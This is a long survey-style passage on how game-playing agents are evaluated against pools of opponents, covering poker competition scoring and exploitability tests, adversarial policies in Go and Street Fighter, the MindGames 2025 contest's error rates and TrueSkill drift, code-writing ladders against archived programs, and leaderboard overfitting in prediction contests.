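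In 2017 Intermission won the no-limit event under both scoring rules, but PokerBot5 came second on total bankroll and fifth in the run-off. *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available* (Waugh, 2017) lists PokerBot5's average winnings on total bankroll as 327 thousandths of a big blind per hand, less than 3 thousandths behind Intermission, and gives only about 65% confidence in the order of the two. In the run-off PokerBot5 lost an average of 209 thousandths per hand to the four programs above it, so it must have won an average of roughly 600 thousandths per hand from the other eight.

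#### What each rule rewards

Rubin and Watson describe two approaches that entrants can take. The first is to build a program that aims for a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game like this is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Such a program is hard to exploit but wins less than it could from weak opponents. The second is to model an opponent's mistakes and take advantage of them, which makes the program easier to exploit, especially if the model is wrong.

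Total bankroll scoring rewards exploiting opponents only if enough of them are weak. In the 2012 limit event, Alberta's bankroll entry generated new strategies during play to exploit its opponents and came fourth. A team member writing in IEEE Spectrum suspected that many rivals played close to equilibrium, which left little to exploit, and thought the team's ordinary equilibrium program would often have done better.

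The run-off is the better rule for testing how a program does against strong opponents, but it can discard evidence of a weakness. In the 2006 bankroll tournament, BluffBot beat Monash-BPP, Monash-BPP beat Teddy, and Teddy beat BluffBot. Teddy was the only entry besides the winner to beat BluffBot, but it had the worst total, so a run-off would have removed it first. An organiser who wants to measure robustness should therefore publish the results of every pairing alongside either ranking.

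### An opponent that knows the program's strategy

Both rules measure how programs do against the other entries. Lisý and Bowling built a test opponent, called local best response, to estimate how much a program could lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. Local best response plays ordinary hands of poker but, unlike a normal opponent, can find out how likely the program is to fold, call or raise with any private cards it might hold.

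1. At the start of a hand, it treats every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the program's actions, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. Cards with which the program would often have taken that action become more likely.
3. It goes through every possible set of remaining shared cards to calculate its chance of winning.
4. It estimates the value of each available action, assuming that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody bets again.
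5. It takes the action with the highest value, or folds if none is worth more than zero.

Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, $b$ the size of the bet on top of that, $f$ the chance that the program folds, and $w$ the test opponent's chance of winning if it doesn't. The estimated value of the bet is

$$U(b) = fP + (1-f)\left[w(P+b) - (1-w)(c+b)\right].$$

For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the test opponent has nothing to call. If it bets 100, the program folds half the time, and the test opponent wins 40% of the remaining hands. The bet is worth $50 + 0.5 \times (80 - 60) = 60$ chips. If the test opponent would win half the time without betting, checking is worth only 50 chips, so the test opponent bets.

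This method looks only one action ahead, so its winnings are only a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

#### More than folding every hand would cost

Lisý and Bowling tested the second- and third-placed programs of 2016 (Slumbot and Act1) and two earlier versions of Hyperborean, from Bowling's group. The table gives the test opponent's average winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the last two columns, the opponent could bet only in the final two rounds, because it otherwise tended to bet too much too early.

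| Program | Folding and calling only | Two bet sizes allowed | 56 bet sizes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |

A program that always folds loses an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, because it alternates between losing the big blind and the small blind. Even Act1, the least exploitable of the four, lost more than four times that to the test opponent.

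This comparison covers only the worst case, so it doesn't make folding a good way to play. A program that always folds loses about 750 per hand to every opponent, which is worse than the average of 564 that the last-placed program lost in 2017. Slumbot lost only about 12 per hand to the 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8.

Lisý and Bowling could not test Baby Tartanian8 before their deadline, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because of how its developers had compressed its strategy. The full strategy took up 16 terabytes, and the competition allowed 200 gigabytes (Brown and Sandholm, 2016, *Baby Tartanian8*). To make it fit, Brown and Sandholm had the program always take the same action in a given situation after the first betting round, instead of choosing randomly between several.

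Much of the weakness came from another simplification, the grouping of similar hands. No-limit poker is too large to solve directly, so the programs played every hand in a group the same way. The test opponent did not group hands. It won thousands even when it used only bet sizes that the programs had almost always planned for, so unfamiliar bets were not the main problem.

The study also tested a program that was not a competition entry. This program did not group cards, but it had planned for only a few bet sizes. The test opponent lost 536 per hand when limited to those sizes, although a full best response with the same limit would have won 90. When the test opponent could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 per hand. A developer who ran only the first test might have wrongly concluded that the program was safe.

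#### Why the competition did not reveal it

The top three programs of 2016 finished within 24 milli-big-blinds (thousandths of a big blind) per hand of one another, while the test opponent won thousands of milli-big-blinds per hand. None of the entrants could query a rival's program to find out how it would play each possible hand. The memory wipes also gave programs that adapt during play little time to find a weakness.

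The entries' similarity also mattered. The top three all grouped cards, approximated an equilibrium for the simplified game and translated the result back into real poker. None was designed to look for the mistakes this approach causes. If every entry has the same kind of weakness and none exploits it, their results against each other can be very close even though each could lose heavily to an outsider that does.

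Slumbot fell to sixth in the 2017 run-off and seventh on total bankroll. DeepStack, a program from the same year that works out its strategy during play, did much better against local best response, beating it. This is encouraging, though the program that did not group cards also beat one version of the test and lost badly to another.

### The same problem in Go and fighting games

The adversaries first described in 2022 beat the Go program KataGo by tricking it into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and that human experts could learn it and consistently beat such programs without a computer's help.

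Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness. Later defences included further training and a different network design. As of 2024, some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries could still beat the defended programs.

*FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in the fighting game Street Fighter. It trained agents with five multi-agent methods, then froze the highest-rated ones and trained a new opponent against each. These opponents won between 88% and 100% of their fights on average. One frozen agent, produced by league training, was rated 1682, and another, produced by a simpler method, was rated 1080. Elo predicts that the stronger player wins 97% of games at that gap. But the opponents trained against these two agents won 94% and 96% of their fights respectively, so the two were about equally easy for a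 dedicated opponent to beat.

People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks, even though the agents defended themselves when attacked. This was an informal test of agents trained without human demonstrations, and methods may have improved since 2024. It still shows that finding a weakness doesn't always take millions of training games.

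### Does the worst case matter if nobody plays it?

A program's losses to a perfectly chosen opponent arguably don't matter if it never meets one, and the poker results give this view some support. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, although Act1 was less exploitable. At the 2012 event, Michael Johanson of the Alberta group showed that the program closest to equilibrium had not always won earlier limit run-offs. A developer who cares only about the next competition may reasonably focus on beating likely entrants.

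The local best response opponent is also unrealistic, since few real opponents can look up what a program would do with every possible hand. Its winnings measure how much an opponent could gain by exploiting a weakness, but they don't measure how likely anyone is to find it.

The Go and Street Fighter results are harder to dismiss. People used simple tactics in both games, and in Go they could copy one that a machine had already found. Once someone publishes such a tactic, opponents who could never have discovered it can use it. The reply is therefore most convincing for a program that plays only one event, and much less convincing for one that stays unchanged on a public server where people have a reason to beat it.

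Organisers could run a worst-case test after the final, when entries are frozen and nobody can use the results to win. Lisý and Bowling's slowest setting took up to 8 hours per thousand hands, and they played 100,000 hands for each result. With 10 to 20 copies running at once on a 24-core machine, as in their work, the test would take at most two to three and a half days per program.

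## MindGames at NeurIPS 2025: an open ladder followed by a frozen final

MindGames, a contest at NeurIPS 2025, is relevant here for its format, an open ladder followed by a final between frozen entries. Most entries were agents built on language models, and only some teams trained theirs by reinforcement learning. The organisers later checked what their ranking had measured and found that a large share of matches in two of the four games contained an invalid move.

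### Four games played in text

The games ran on a platform that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TextArena*, describe as an open-source collection of competitive text games for language models. MindGames used four:

- In *Colonel Blotto* (two players), each player secretly divides up to 20 units among three fields. Whoever wins most of the fields wins the round, and whoever wins most of the rounds wins the game.
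- In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma* (three players), the players chat and then each chooses to cooperate with or defect against each of the others. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The highest total wins.
- In *Codenames* (two teams of two), one partner gives a one-word clue to help the other find their team's words on a board of 25. The clue may not contain any word on the board.
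- In *Secret Mafia* (six players), two mafia members know each other and the other four players don't know who they are. The mafia choose a victim each night, and everyone still in the game discusses and votes on whom to eliminate each day. The mafia win once they are at least as numerous as the others.

NeurIPS's *The MindGames Challenge* describes the competition's aim as testing "theory of mind", which covers modelling what others believe, detecting deception and coordinating under uncertainty. Guertler and Cheng (2025) point out in *MindGames (NeurIPS 2025 Competition)* that everything a player writes in a conversational game becomes part of what the next player reads. An agent may therefore fail because an unfamiliar opponent phrases something strangely, even if the opponent's move is ordinary.

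### The ladder and the final

The contest had two tracks, one for Secret Mafia and one for the other three games. Each track had an Efficient division for small models with openly available weights and an Unlimited division for any model. *Neurips 2025 Competition (Call for Participation)* (Yao, 2025) gives the Efficient limit as 8 billion parameters, but the organisers later gave it as under 9 billion.

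The first stage was an open ladder from 7 July to 7 October 2025. To qualify for the final, an agent had to play at least 15 games of Secret Mafia, or 10 of each other game, in the last two weeks. The organisers added their own baseline agents when few entrants were online. These baselines were always available and never changed, so some entrants could raise their ratings by repeatedly beating the weak ones.

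The final ran from 24 October to 10 November and again used TrueSkill ratings. The organisers froze the qualifying teams' submissions and reset all ratings, so no agent kept points won from weak baselines or earned by an earlier version. Because the reset also discarded what the ladder had established about each agent, the organisers required at least 50 final games in Secret Mafia and 30 in each of the others.

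Codenames in the Unlimited division shows why a minimum number of games is necessary. The six highest-rated agents had played between one and five games each, and the top one had won its only game. The seventh, with 75 games, was the highest-rated agent that met the minimum. But even after 30 games, a win rate near one half has a 95% margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the minimum excludes high ratings based on a few lucky games but doesn't reliably separate similar agents.

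The freeze was also stricter in the Efficient division, where the organisers collected the agents' code and ran everything themselves over three days. In the Unlimited division, teams submitted models to a live system over two weekends, and the published top tens include twelve versions from a single team. A team with that many versions has more chances to get a lucky rating, as on the football ladder.

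### Participation

The contest drew 944 agents from 76 teams, which played 25,307 ladder games and 4,264 final games. In the call for participation, Yao promised $500 in computing credits to every team with a valid submission, in addition to a prize pool of more than $10,000. The credits would total $38,000 for 76 teams, so these incentives may explain part of the turnout.

The final was much smaller. Judging by the game counts, only five agents played in the Efficient division's multi-game track and seven in its Secret Mafia track. The organisers say the qualified pool was small and more than 15 active agents per track would probably give steadier ratings.

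### One small model wins both divisions

The In2AI team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. According to the organisers, the same trained model came first in both divisions of the multi-game track, ahead of entries that prompted GPT-5, a far larger model.

The final score was the average of an agent's three game ratings. In the Efficient division, In2AI scored 34.2 and the runner-up 26.8, a gap far larger than the stated uncertainties. In2AI's lead came from Blotto, where it won 87% of its games, and the prisoner's dilemma, where it won 98%, but its Codenames rating was only third.

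The Unlimited result was much closer, at 38.0 to 37.1. If the stated uncertainties are standard deviations and are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, which is larger than the difference. In2AI's winning version was also one of the twelve. It is safer to conclude that a trained small model was about as good at these games as the best GPT-5 entry in late 2025.

In2AI's choice of training opponents may have helped. The team trained its model against other models rather than through self-play. The first opponent was a single large open model, which the team instructed to be aggressive, cooperative, unpredictable or analytical. The team then added several leading commercial models to the pool of opponents. The training software stopped a game at any invalid move and recorded which player had made it, so the model also learned to follow the rules.

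RLGaming, the runner-up in the Unlimited division, had trouble with its own small models, which learned to counter the particular Blotto allocations they had met in training and tended to defect against everyone in the prisoner's dilemma. Constant defection can lose this version of the game. If the other two players cooperate with each other and defect against the constant defector, they each get 4 points per round and the defector gets 2. RLGaming's small model won only 1.9% of its 257 prisoner's dilemma games in the final, though it may have had other weaknesses. The contrast with In2AI fits the idea that varied training opponents produce robust policies, but the teams also differed in many other ways, including their base models and training methods.

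### How many games contained an error

The games treat invalid moves differently, which affects how the error rates compare:

| Game | What an invalid move leads to | Ladder games with an error | Final games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The game substitutes "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | Two in a row lose the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue loses the game at once | 85.4% | 38.6% |
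| Secret Mafia | Two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player, and the game corrects some other errors | 77.9% | 50.3% |

The rates fell between the ladder and the final. Teams had fixed some mistakes by then, but the field had also shrunk (from 177 agents to 52 in Codenames, for example), and the agents that dropped out were probably more error-prone.

The organisers consider the prisoner's dilemma and Blotto rankings the easiest to interpret, but the 0% error rate for the prisoner's dilemma excludes garbled decisions. The game treats these as cooperation, so an opponent who defects gets 5 points instead of the 1 for mutual defection. The organisers released the agents' original text, so somebody could count these cases.

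#### From an invalid move to a higher rating

The effect is easiest to follow in Blotto. Suppose two agents both have a rating of 25 and an uncertainty of 1.5.

1. One agent is winning, but it allocates 21 units when the limit is 20. The game lets it try again.
2. It makes the same mistake a second time and loses by forfeit.
3. The game reports a win for the other agent, just as if that agent had won most of the rounds.
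4. TrueSkill receives only the result. It treats the win as evidence of skill and raises the winner's rating by about 0.29 points.

The gain depends on the rating of the agent that forfeited. If that agent had been rated 12 points lower, its opponent would have gained only 0.02 points, because TrueSkill already predicted that the opponent would win. If it had been rated 12 points higher, the gain would have been 0.83. An agent therefore gains little from beating one that always fails, and a lot when a strong one makes a rare mistake.

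In the Efficient final in Blotto, Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, which accounts for most of the errors in the entire Blotto final. An agent from the team Corleone benefited from 71 of these forfeits. It had 73 wins in total, so if every forfeit counted as a win, it won only 2 of its other 112 games. Corleone's win rate of 39.9% is fairly close to RLGaming's 48.1%, but their ratings are much further apart, at 17.4 and 29.8, because Odyssean's rating had fallen to 5.5 and beating it raised an opponent's rating very little. TrueSkill therefore corrected for most of the problem. A qualifying test of ten games would almost certainly have exposed Odyssean's fault before the final.

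#### Codenames: gifts to opponents, losses for partners

Errors were more evenly spread in Codenames, so the ratings could not discount them in the same way. In the Efficient final, 43 of the 74 games ended with an illegal clue.

The organisers report that opponents made errors in 35% to 52% of the top three agents' games, but these counts appear to include errors by partners. The five agents' totals for errors by others add up to 129, exactly three for each of the 43 illegal clues. Each clue was therefore counted once for the clue-giver's partner, who lost because of it, and once for each of the two opponents, who won.

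Other players made 34 errors in games with In2AI's agent. If its partners made a third of them, about 23 of the agent's 39 wins resulted from opponents' errors, and it won about 16 of the 31 games that had no errors. That is close to half, so its Codenames rating is weak evidence of how well it gives or understands clues.

#### Secret Mafia: one bad vote can end the game

In Secret Mafia, an error can decide the game almost immediately. Suppose the mafia eliminate a player on the first night, leaving two mafia members against three others. If one of those three then casts two invalid votes in a row, the game eliminates that player too. The mafia now match the others in number and win, before anyone has had much chance to deduce who they are. Games cut short by an error averaged fewer than three turns, compared with the usual 8 to 12.

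Nearly every game in the Efficient final contained an error. RLGaming's agent, which came first, made errors in 4 of its 130 games, and other players made errors in 129 of them. The organisers conclude that a high rank in this game mainly reflects surviving other agents' failures and should not count as a direct measure of social deduction.

Other players' failures do not always help the survivors, however. The Secret Mafia counts also seem to include errors by the agent's own teammates. If all six players are equally likely to err, 53% of other players' errors come from the opposing side and 47% from the agent's own. An agent benefits more dependably from making few errors itself.

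Most of the errors also came from the weakest entries. An agent from the team Order of the Phoenix, which finished fifth of seven, played in 132 of the 133 games and made errors in 111 of them. The four agents above it made errors in at most 25 games combined. Because each game needed six of the seven agents, a few error-prone entries could affect almost every result.

Avoiding errors does not fully explain the ranking in Secret Mafia. Odyssean's agent made no errors in 106 games but came third, with a win rate of 46%. RLGaming came first with 73% and Tungsten second with 64%. Skill at the game may explain the rest of the difference.

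The organisers suggest that other contests should not treat a ranking as evidence of strategic skill if more than about 30% of games contain an error and games that end early typically stop before half their usual length. This rule is easy to apply, but the organisers chose it to fit four games they had already examined, so others would need to test it elsewhere.

### A winner rated below a newcomer

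The winner of Secret Mafia in the Unlimited division, Revac_8 from the team Phoebus, won 82.7% of its 52 games and finished with a rating of 13.9. New agents start at 25. The winner of the Efficient division, a small model, had a higher rating (27.2) but a lower win rate (73.1%). A rating only has meaning relative to the pool in which the agent earned it, so Revac_8's lower rating does not show that it was worse than a new agent or the small model.

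The organisers give two explanations. The first, which could account for part of the effect, is that the Unlimited pool was broader and included baselines with fixed ratings. One agent in the pool, built on gpt-oss-120b and probably a baseline, played 538 games and had a rating of −3.7. An agent rated 25 gains almost nothing by beating such an opponent, but its rating falls sharply if it loses. The second explanation is that strong results did not always become consistent dominance over opponents. This is less convincing for an agent that won more than 80% of its games.

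Fixed baselines cannot be the only cause, because ratings also fell in the Efficient division, where the seven agents played only one another and finished with an average rating of 14.1. The five agents in the Efficient multi-game track averaged between 24.3 and 26.3 at the end in each of their three games, close to the starting value.

A likely cause is that the two sides in Secret Mafia differ in size. Standard TrueSkill adds up the skills of a team's members, so in a game of six newcomers, the two mafia members total 50 and the other four players total 100. Under this model, the mafia have only about a 1.4% chance of winning, but the organisers found that agents did better as mafia than in other roles. When the mafia win among newcomers, each of the two gains about 7.7 points and each of the other four loses 7.7, which lowers the average of all six by 2.6. When the larger side wins, each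 rating moves by only about 0.1. Ratings would therefore drift down until the larger side's predicted chance of winning was no longer so high.

The organisers do not mention this possibility, and whether it applies depends on how they implemented TrueSkill. They have released the games, so anyone could recompute the ratings, adjusting for role, and see whether the drift disappears. If it does, an agent's rating in this game partly reflected how often it happened to be in the mafia.

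### Rating against total reward

The organisers also compared the ratings with total reward, which adds 1 for a win and subtracts 1 for a loss. In the multi-game track, total reward ranged from about −120 to at least 150, while most ratings fell between 0 and 50. They note that agents with similar ratings can differ greatly in total performance. However, total reward also depends on the number of games played, so an agent that wins 60% of 200 games gets a higher total than one that wins 90% of 40.

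They describe a sharper disagreement between rating and reward in Secret Mafia. Small models had positive ratings but almost no net reward, while Unlimited models earned more reward but had lower ratings. They attribute the small models' results partly to matches between similar agents, who win about as often as they lose, and partly to wins from other players' errors.

This description does not fit their own win rates well. RLGaming's winning agent had 95 wins and 35 losses, for a total reward of +60, while Revac_8 had 43 wins and 9 losses, for a total of +34. The small model therefore leads on both rating and total reward, and Revac_8 leads only on reward per game. These figures don't show which agent was stronger, because the two played in different pools. The organisers are still right, more broadly, that a contest should publish several measures, along with how many games ended because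 of the agent's own errors and how many because of other players' errors.

### MG-Ref: a fixed set of opponents

After the contest, the organisers created MG-Ref, which lets developers test a new agent without a live ladder. It consists of frozen Efficient entries that had high ratings and made relatively few errors. The opponents for the multi-game track come from In2AI, STARS and RLGaming, and those for Secret Mafia come from RLGaming, Tungsten, Odyssean and Phoebus.

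A new agent plays 198 games on a fixed schedule:

| Game | Games | How the schedule balances them |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | 30 | 3 opponents × 2 seats × 5 repeats |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 36 | 3 pairs of opponents × 3 seats × 2 orders × 2 repeats |
| Codenames | 36 | 4 roles × 3 partners × 3 repeats |
| Secret Mafia | 96 | 4 choices of duplicated opponent × 6 seats × 4 repeats |

Secret Mafia needs a duplicate agent because four reference agents and a newcomer fill only five of the six seats. The game assigns roles by shuffling them, so the schedule does not balance them exactly, but fixed random seeds give every newcomer the same sequence of roles. Only the newcomer's rating changes during the test. Each run also reports win rates by role and separates the newcomer's errors from the other agents' errors.

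Like Melting Pot's fixed groups of co-players, MG-Ref makes results easier to compare than a live pool does, because every newcomer faces the same opponents in the same seats. Nobody can raise a rating by choosing weak opponents. The games still vary, since the output of language models is usually partly random.

The test is also fairly imprecise. For a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points in Blotto and 10 in Secret Mafia. In Codenames, where each role gets only nine games, it is about 33 points. More repeats would narrow these margins without adding new opponents.

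The main loss is variety. The three opponents in the multi-game track all use models with 8 billion parameters, and two of them had win rates of only 17.8% and 1.9% in the prisoner's dilemma final. Corleone's agent, which came second in that game, is missing because the organisers selected agents by overall rank. A newcomer could therefore do well in the prisoner's dilemma by exploiting two weak opponents. Selecting agents that make few errors helps to test strategy, but it also removes some of the erratic behaviour that an agent would meet on an open ladder.

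MG-Ref's opponents also never adapt, whereas rivals on a live ladder can adjust to a new agent's habits before they meet it again. Like the policies released after the IJCAI Neural MMO contest, MG-Ref's opponents stop being unseen once a developer starts adjusting an agent to beat them.

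## Past entries reused as fixed opponents

MG-Ref and the 20 policies released after the IJCAI Neural MMO contest each turn a finished competition into a fixed test. As long as somebody can run the frozen entries, a developer can test a new policy against opponents that many different people built, without waiting for a live event.

Some recurring contests mix old entries with new ones. GIST's *Competition Result* (2022), from a contest for programs that play the strategy game StarCraft, lists four bots from that year, two from 2021 and two from 2019. The old bots enlarge a small field and give different years some opponents in common. But they are often familiar opponents, because organisers may publish their code. Memorial University, for example, offers the submissions to a StarCraft contest for download with their source code, so anyone can practise against them.

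Two recent studies test language models against archives of human-written programs. Each model writes and revises a program, which then plays without the model's help. Neither study involves reinforcement learning, but a learned policy could play against the same archived programs.

### A ladder of human programs

In most *CodeClash* matches (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), two language models competed for 15 rounds. Each model could edit its program before a round and received match logs afterwards. The CodeClash ladder replaces the second model with a series of human-written programs.

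The researchers collected 58 programs for RobotRumble, a game of fighting robots, and 264 for Core War, in which programs try to crash one another inside a shared computer memory. To rank them, they played every pair, with 250 simulations per pair in RobotRumble and 4,000 in Core War. That makes about 413,000 simulations for the first game and 139 million for the second, which is feasible only because the programs are small and fast. They then fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to all the results. A climb works like this:

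1. The model starts with a copy of the weakest program.
2. It plays seven rounds against the current opponent and can edit its program before each one.
3. It advances if it wins enough of the seven rounds, including the last.
4. It keeps its program as it stands and meets the next-strongest opponent.
5. The run ends the first time it fails to advance. Its score is the position of the strongest program it beat, counting up from the weakest, and the best of five runs counts.

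The paper defines "enough" in two ways. The main text requires a majority of the seven rounds, while the appendix requires only three, even though that rule is described there as stricter than a majority. If rounds are independent, a model facing an equally strong opponent would advance 33% of the time under the first rule and 45% under the second.

No model reached the top of either ladder. The table shows how far each of four models climbed and its Elo rating against other models in the same games.

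| Model | Core War rating | Core War ladder (of 264) | RobotRumble rating | RobotRumble ladder (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

The two rankings of these four models are close to opposite in both games, although Yang, Lieret and colleagues call the rankings broadly consistent. GPT-5 mini had the lowest Core War rating of the eight models in the study, yet it climbed to within four places of the top.

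Luck probably doesn't explain the reversal, although it affects any climb that ends at the first failure. A model with a 95% chance of getting past each opponent would get past fifty in a row only about 8% of the time. But when the researchers reran three of the models with different editing software, no best score moved by more than two places, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped at 205 in Core War both times. One awkward opponent may have blocked it there. It never played the programs above, so the ladder cannot show whether it would have beaten them.

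The researchers chose human programs because a static opponent removes the variation that a second model's edits would cause, and because it costs much less. The first reason is sound. A single round does cost less, since only one model has to work, but a long climb needs many rounds. To reach position 260 in Core War, GPT-5 mini had to get past 260 opponents. That took 1,820 rounds if it played all seven rounds against each opponent, compared with the 1,050 Core War rounds each model played for the main ranking.

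Both collections are public, so some of these programs may have been in the models' training data. Even a program absent from that data was unseen only in the first round. By the seventh round, which the model had to win, it had logs from the previous six. Most runs ended because the model lost that last round rather than because it lost most of the seven. The ladder therefore tests how well a model adapts to a fixed opponent. The share of first rounds a model wins would better measure its robustness to unseen opponents.

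### Revising code against a competition's archive

In October 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues tested newer models on the archive of the Tsinghua University Agent Competition, which has a new game each year (*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*). The study covers 12 of the games and 1,920 programs. Some entrants submitted several related versions, so there were fewer independent authors than programs.

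A language model working through a coding tool received the rules, the leaderboard and the source code of the program ranked 40th. It could not read the other opponents' code. It had two kinds of feedback to spend:

- It could make 128 opponent tests, choosing up to eight opponents per request. These returned detailed replays.
- It could make 16 full-pool evaluations against every archived program in the game. These returned an Elo rating, a rank and the result against each opponent.

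A run's final score was its best rating in any full-pool evaluation, and a run stopped as soon as it reached first place. The researchers ran each combination of model and game three times and reported the median. The table gives the final ranks of Opus 5.5, the strongest entrant, and GLM-5.3, which the researchers used for their follow-up experiments. It also gives the range across all seven models.

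| Game | Programs in pool | Opus 5.5 | GLM-5.3 | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 44 | 1 | 1 | 1–10 |
| SnakeGo | 141 | 1 | 4 | 1–5 |
| Rollman | 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MoneCraft | 112 | 1 | 1 | 1–9 |
| AntWar | 114 | 5 | 5 | 5–11 |
| LostSpace | 111 | 1 | 2 | 1–77 |
| AquaWar | 170 | 1 | 1 | 1–33 |
| Generals | 197 | 10 | 17 | 10–58 |
| Dorado | 323 | 2 | 2 | 2–156 |
| Miracle | 253 | 6 | 26 | 6–26 |
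| LOTA | 200 | 15 | 22 | 15–74 |
| AntWar2 | 191 | 5 | 9 | 5–34 |

Opus 5.5 came first in six of the twelve games, and no model did in the rest. A model comes first if its rating is higher than that of every archived program, even if it doesn't beat the best human program head to head.

Yang, Liu and colleagues link the weaker results to longer rules. Models topped five of the six games with the shortest rule descriptions and only one of the six with the longest. But the six games with the shortest rules also have the six smallest pools, so these results cannot show whether rule length or pool size explains the difference. A small pool probably contains fewer excellent programs, and it is easier to tune a program to 44 opponents than to 323.

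#### How many opponents to test at once

The follow-up experiments used three of the games, Pacman, AntWar and Miracle. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 had to test against one, two, four or eight opponents per request, with the total across requests still fixed at 128. Four worked best in Pacman and Miracle, and two in AntWar. These results are plausible because testing eight opponents per request uses up the allowance after 16 requests, which leaves few chances to revise the program. With only one opponent per request, a change that helps against that opponent may hurt against the rest.

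The evidence for an ideal number of opponents is weak, however, because runs under the same settings differed so much. With four opponents per request, GLM-5.3 reached a rating of 2704 in Pacman in this experiment and 2097 in another that used the same settings. In AntWar, it scored 314 points higher with two opponents (1433) than with eight (1119), but two sets of AntWar runs in which the model chose the number itself differed by 345 points.

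Another experiment varied which opponents the model could test its programs against. The model did worst in all three games when it could test against only the top four programs, perhaps because losing every match reveals little about what to fix.

#### No opponents held out

The same evaluations against every archived program guided the revisions and supplied the final score, so the researchers held out no opponents. Yang, Liu and colleagues state in an appendix that the results do not measure generalisation to unseen opponents. The ranks show how well a model can improve a program against a known pool.

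Some of the improvement would probably carry over to new opponents. In Dorado, a game of mining and combat, GLM-5.3's program climbed from 41st to 2nd. One revision stopped it from counting dead miners as working. Another concentrated upgrades on two heroes and lifted it from 14th to 3rd. Changes like these should help against almost any opponent. A later change let the program counterattack only after sustained aggression nearby, and its benefit could depend more on how the archived programs attack.

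### How unseen opponents become familiar

An archive's programs never change, but a developer learns more about them with each test, most obviously from replays. GLM-5.3's rating in Pacman was 2236 with detailed replays and 1710 when it learned only whether it had won. A developer can also learn from matches between other programs. In a further experiment, GLM-5.3 could watch only matches between archived programs, though it still received results for its own programs against the full pool. It climbed from 27th to 15th in Miracle and from 10th to 1st in Pacman.

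Keeping the best of several versions also inflates the rating here, as it does on the football ladder, even if nobody watches a replay. Versions that are equally good in general may still differ in how well they suit this particular pool. If there are 16 such versions and these differences have a standard deviation of 30 rating points (an invented figure), the best version's rating will be about 53 points too high on average. Playing more matches won't remove this error, because the opponents stay the same.

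Training against a large archive can still improve a policy. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used language models to evolve Core War programs, training each one against all the earlier ones. They describe the resulting programs as generally robust.

### The leaderboard problem in prediction contests

Organisers of prediction contests have the same difficulty. Entrants submit predicted labels, such as which photographs people will like, and the leaderboard scores them against hidden true labels. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how badly ordinary feedback can fail with a simple attack:

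1. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses. Each is right about half the time.
2. The leaderboard reveals which sets did slightly better than half.
3. The attacker keeps those and takes a majority vote among them for every label.

The vote scores well on the leaderboard although the attacker knows nothing about the photographs. With $k$ submissions and $n$ hidden labels, the leaderboard's error grows in proportion to

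$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of submissions therefore doubles the error. With 4,000 hidden labels, the false advantage is about 3.6 percentage points after 100 submissions and 7.1 after 400, according to a standard approximation. The vote is still right only half the time on labels outside the leaderboard.

The damage comes from using earlier scores to choose later submissions. If the entrant had fixed all $k$ submissions in advance, the largest error would grow only as $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the guarantee for adaptive submissions as exponentially worse in $k$.

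#### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt call their remedy the Ladder, a name unrelated to ladders of opponents. The leaderboard publishes a submission's score, rounded, only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again. The attacker therefore can't tell which poor guesses were slightly better than others. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can get at most about a hundred new scores, however many submissions they make.

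The error then stays below a multiple of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions $k$. A second version sets the margin automatically from how much the two submissions' errors vary.

Ordinary entrants seldom do as much damage as the attacker. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest on photo quality with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. They found little overfitting under Kaggle's own system, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large 2019 study of Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues that also found little evidence of overfitting. One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that competing models resemble one another. A thousand submissions that make mostly the same mistakes lead to much less overfitting to the hidden labels than a thousand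 unrelated ones.

#### From labels to opponents

Blum and Hardt proved their results for prediction contests, not games, and assumed that the hidden examples are drawn independently from the population of interest. An archive of programs doesn't fit this assumption, because it contains several versions by the same author, and next year's opponents may use methods that nobody in the archive tried. Even a policy's first score against the archive therefore doesn't guarantee how well it will do against new opponents.

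A large pool of opponents should be harder to overfit by accident than a prediction contest's test set. An entrant in a prediction contest can change one label and leave the others alone, whereas a change that beats one opponent usually affects results against many. But overfitting could also be easier in games, because a program that recognises an opponent from its opening moves can switch to a prepared counter, much as the Melting Pot winners recognised their own copies. The Tsinghua archive's full-pool evaluations also return the result against every opponent, which gives a developer far more information than one overall score.

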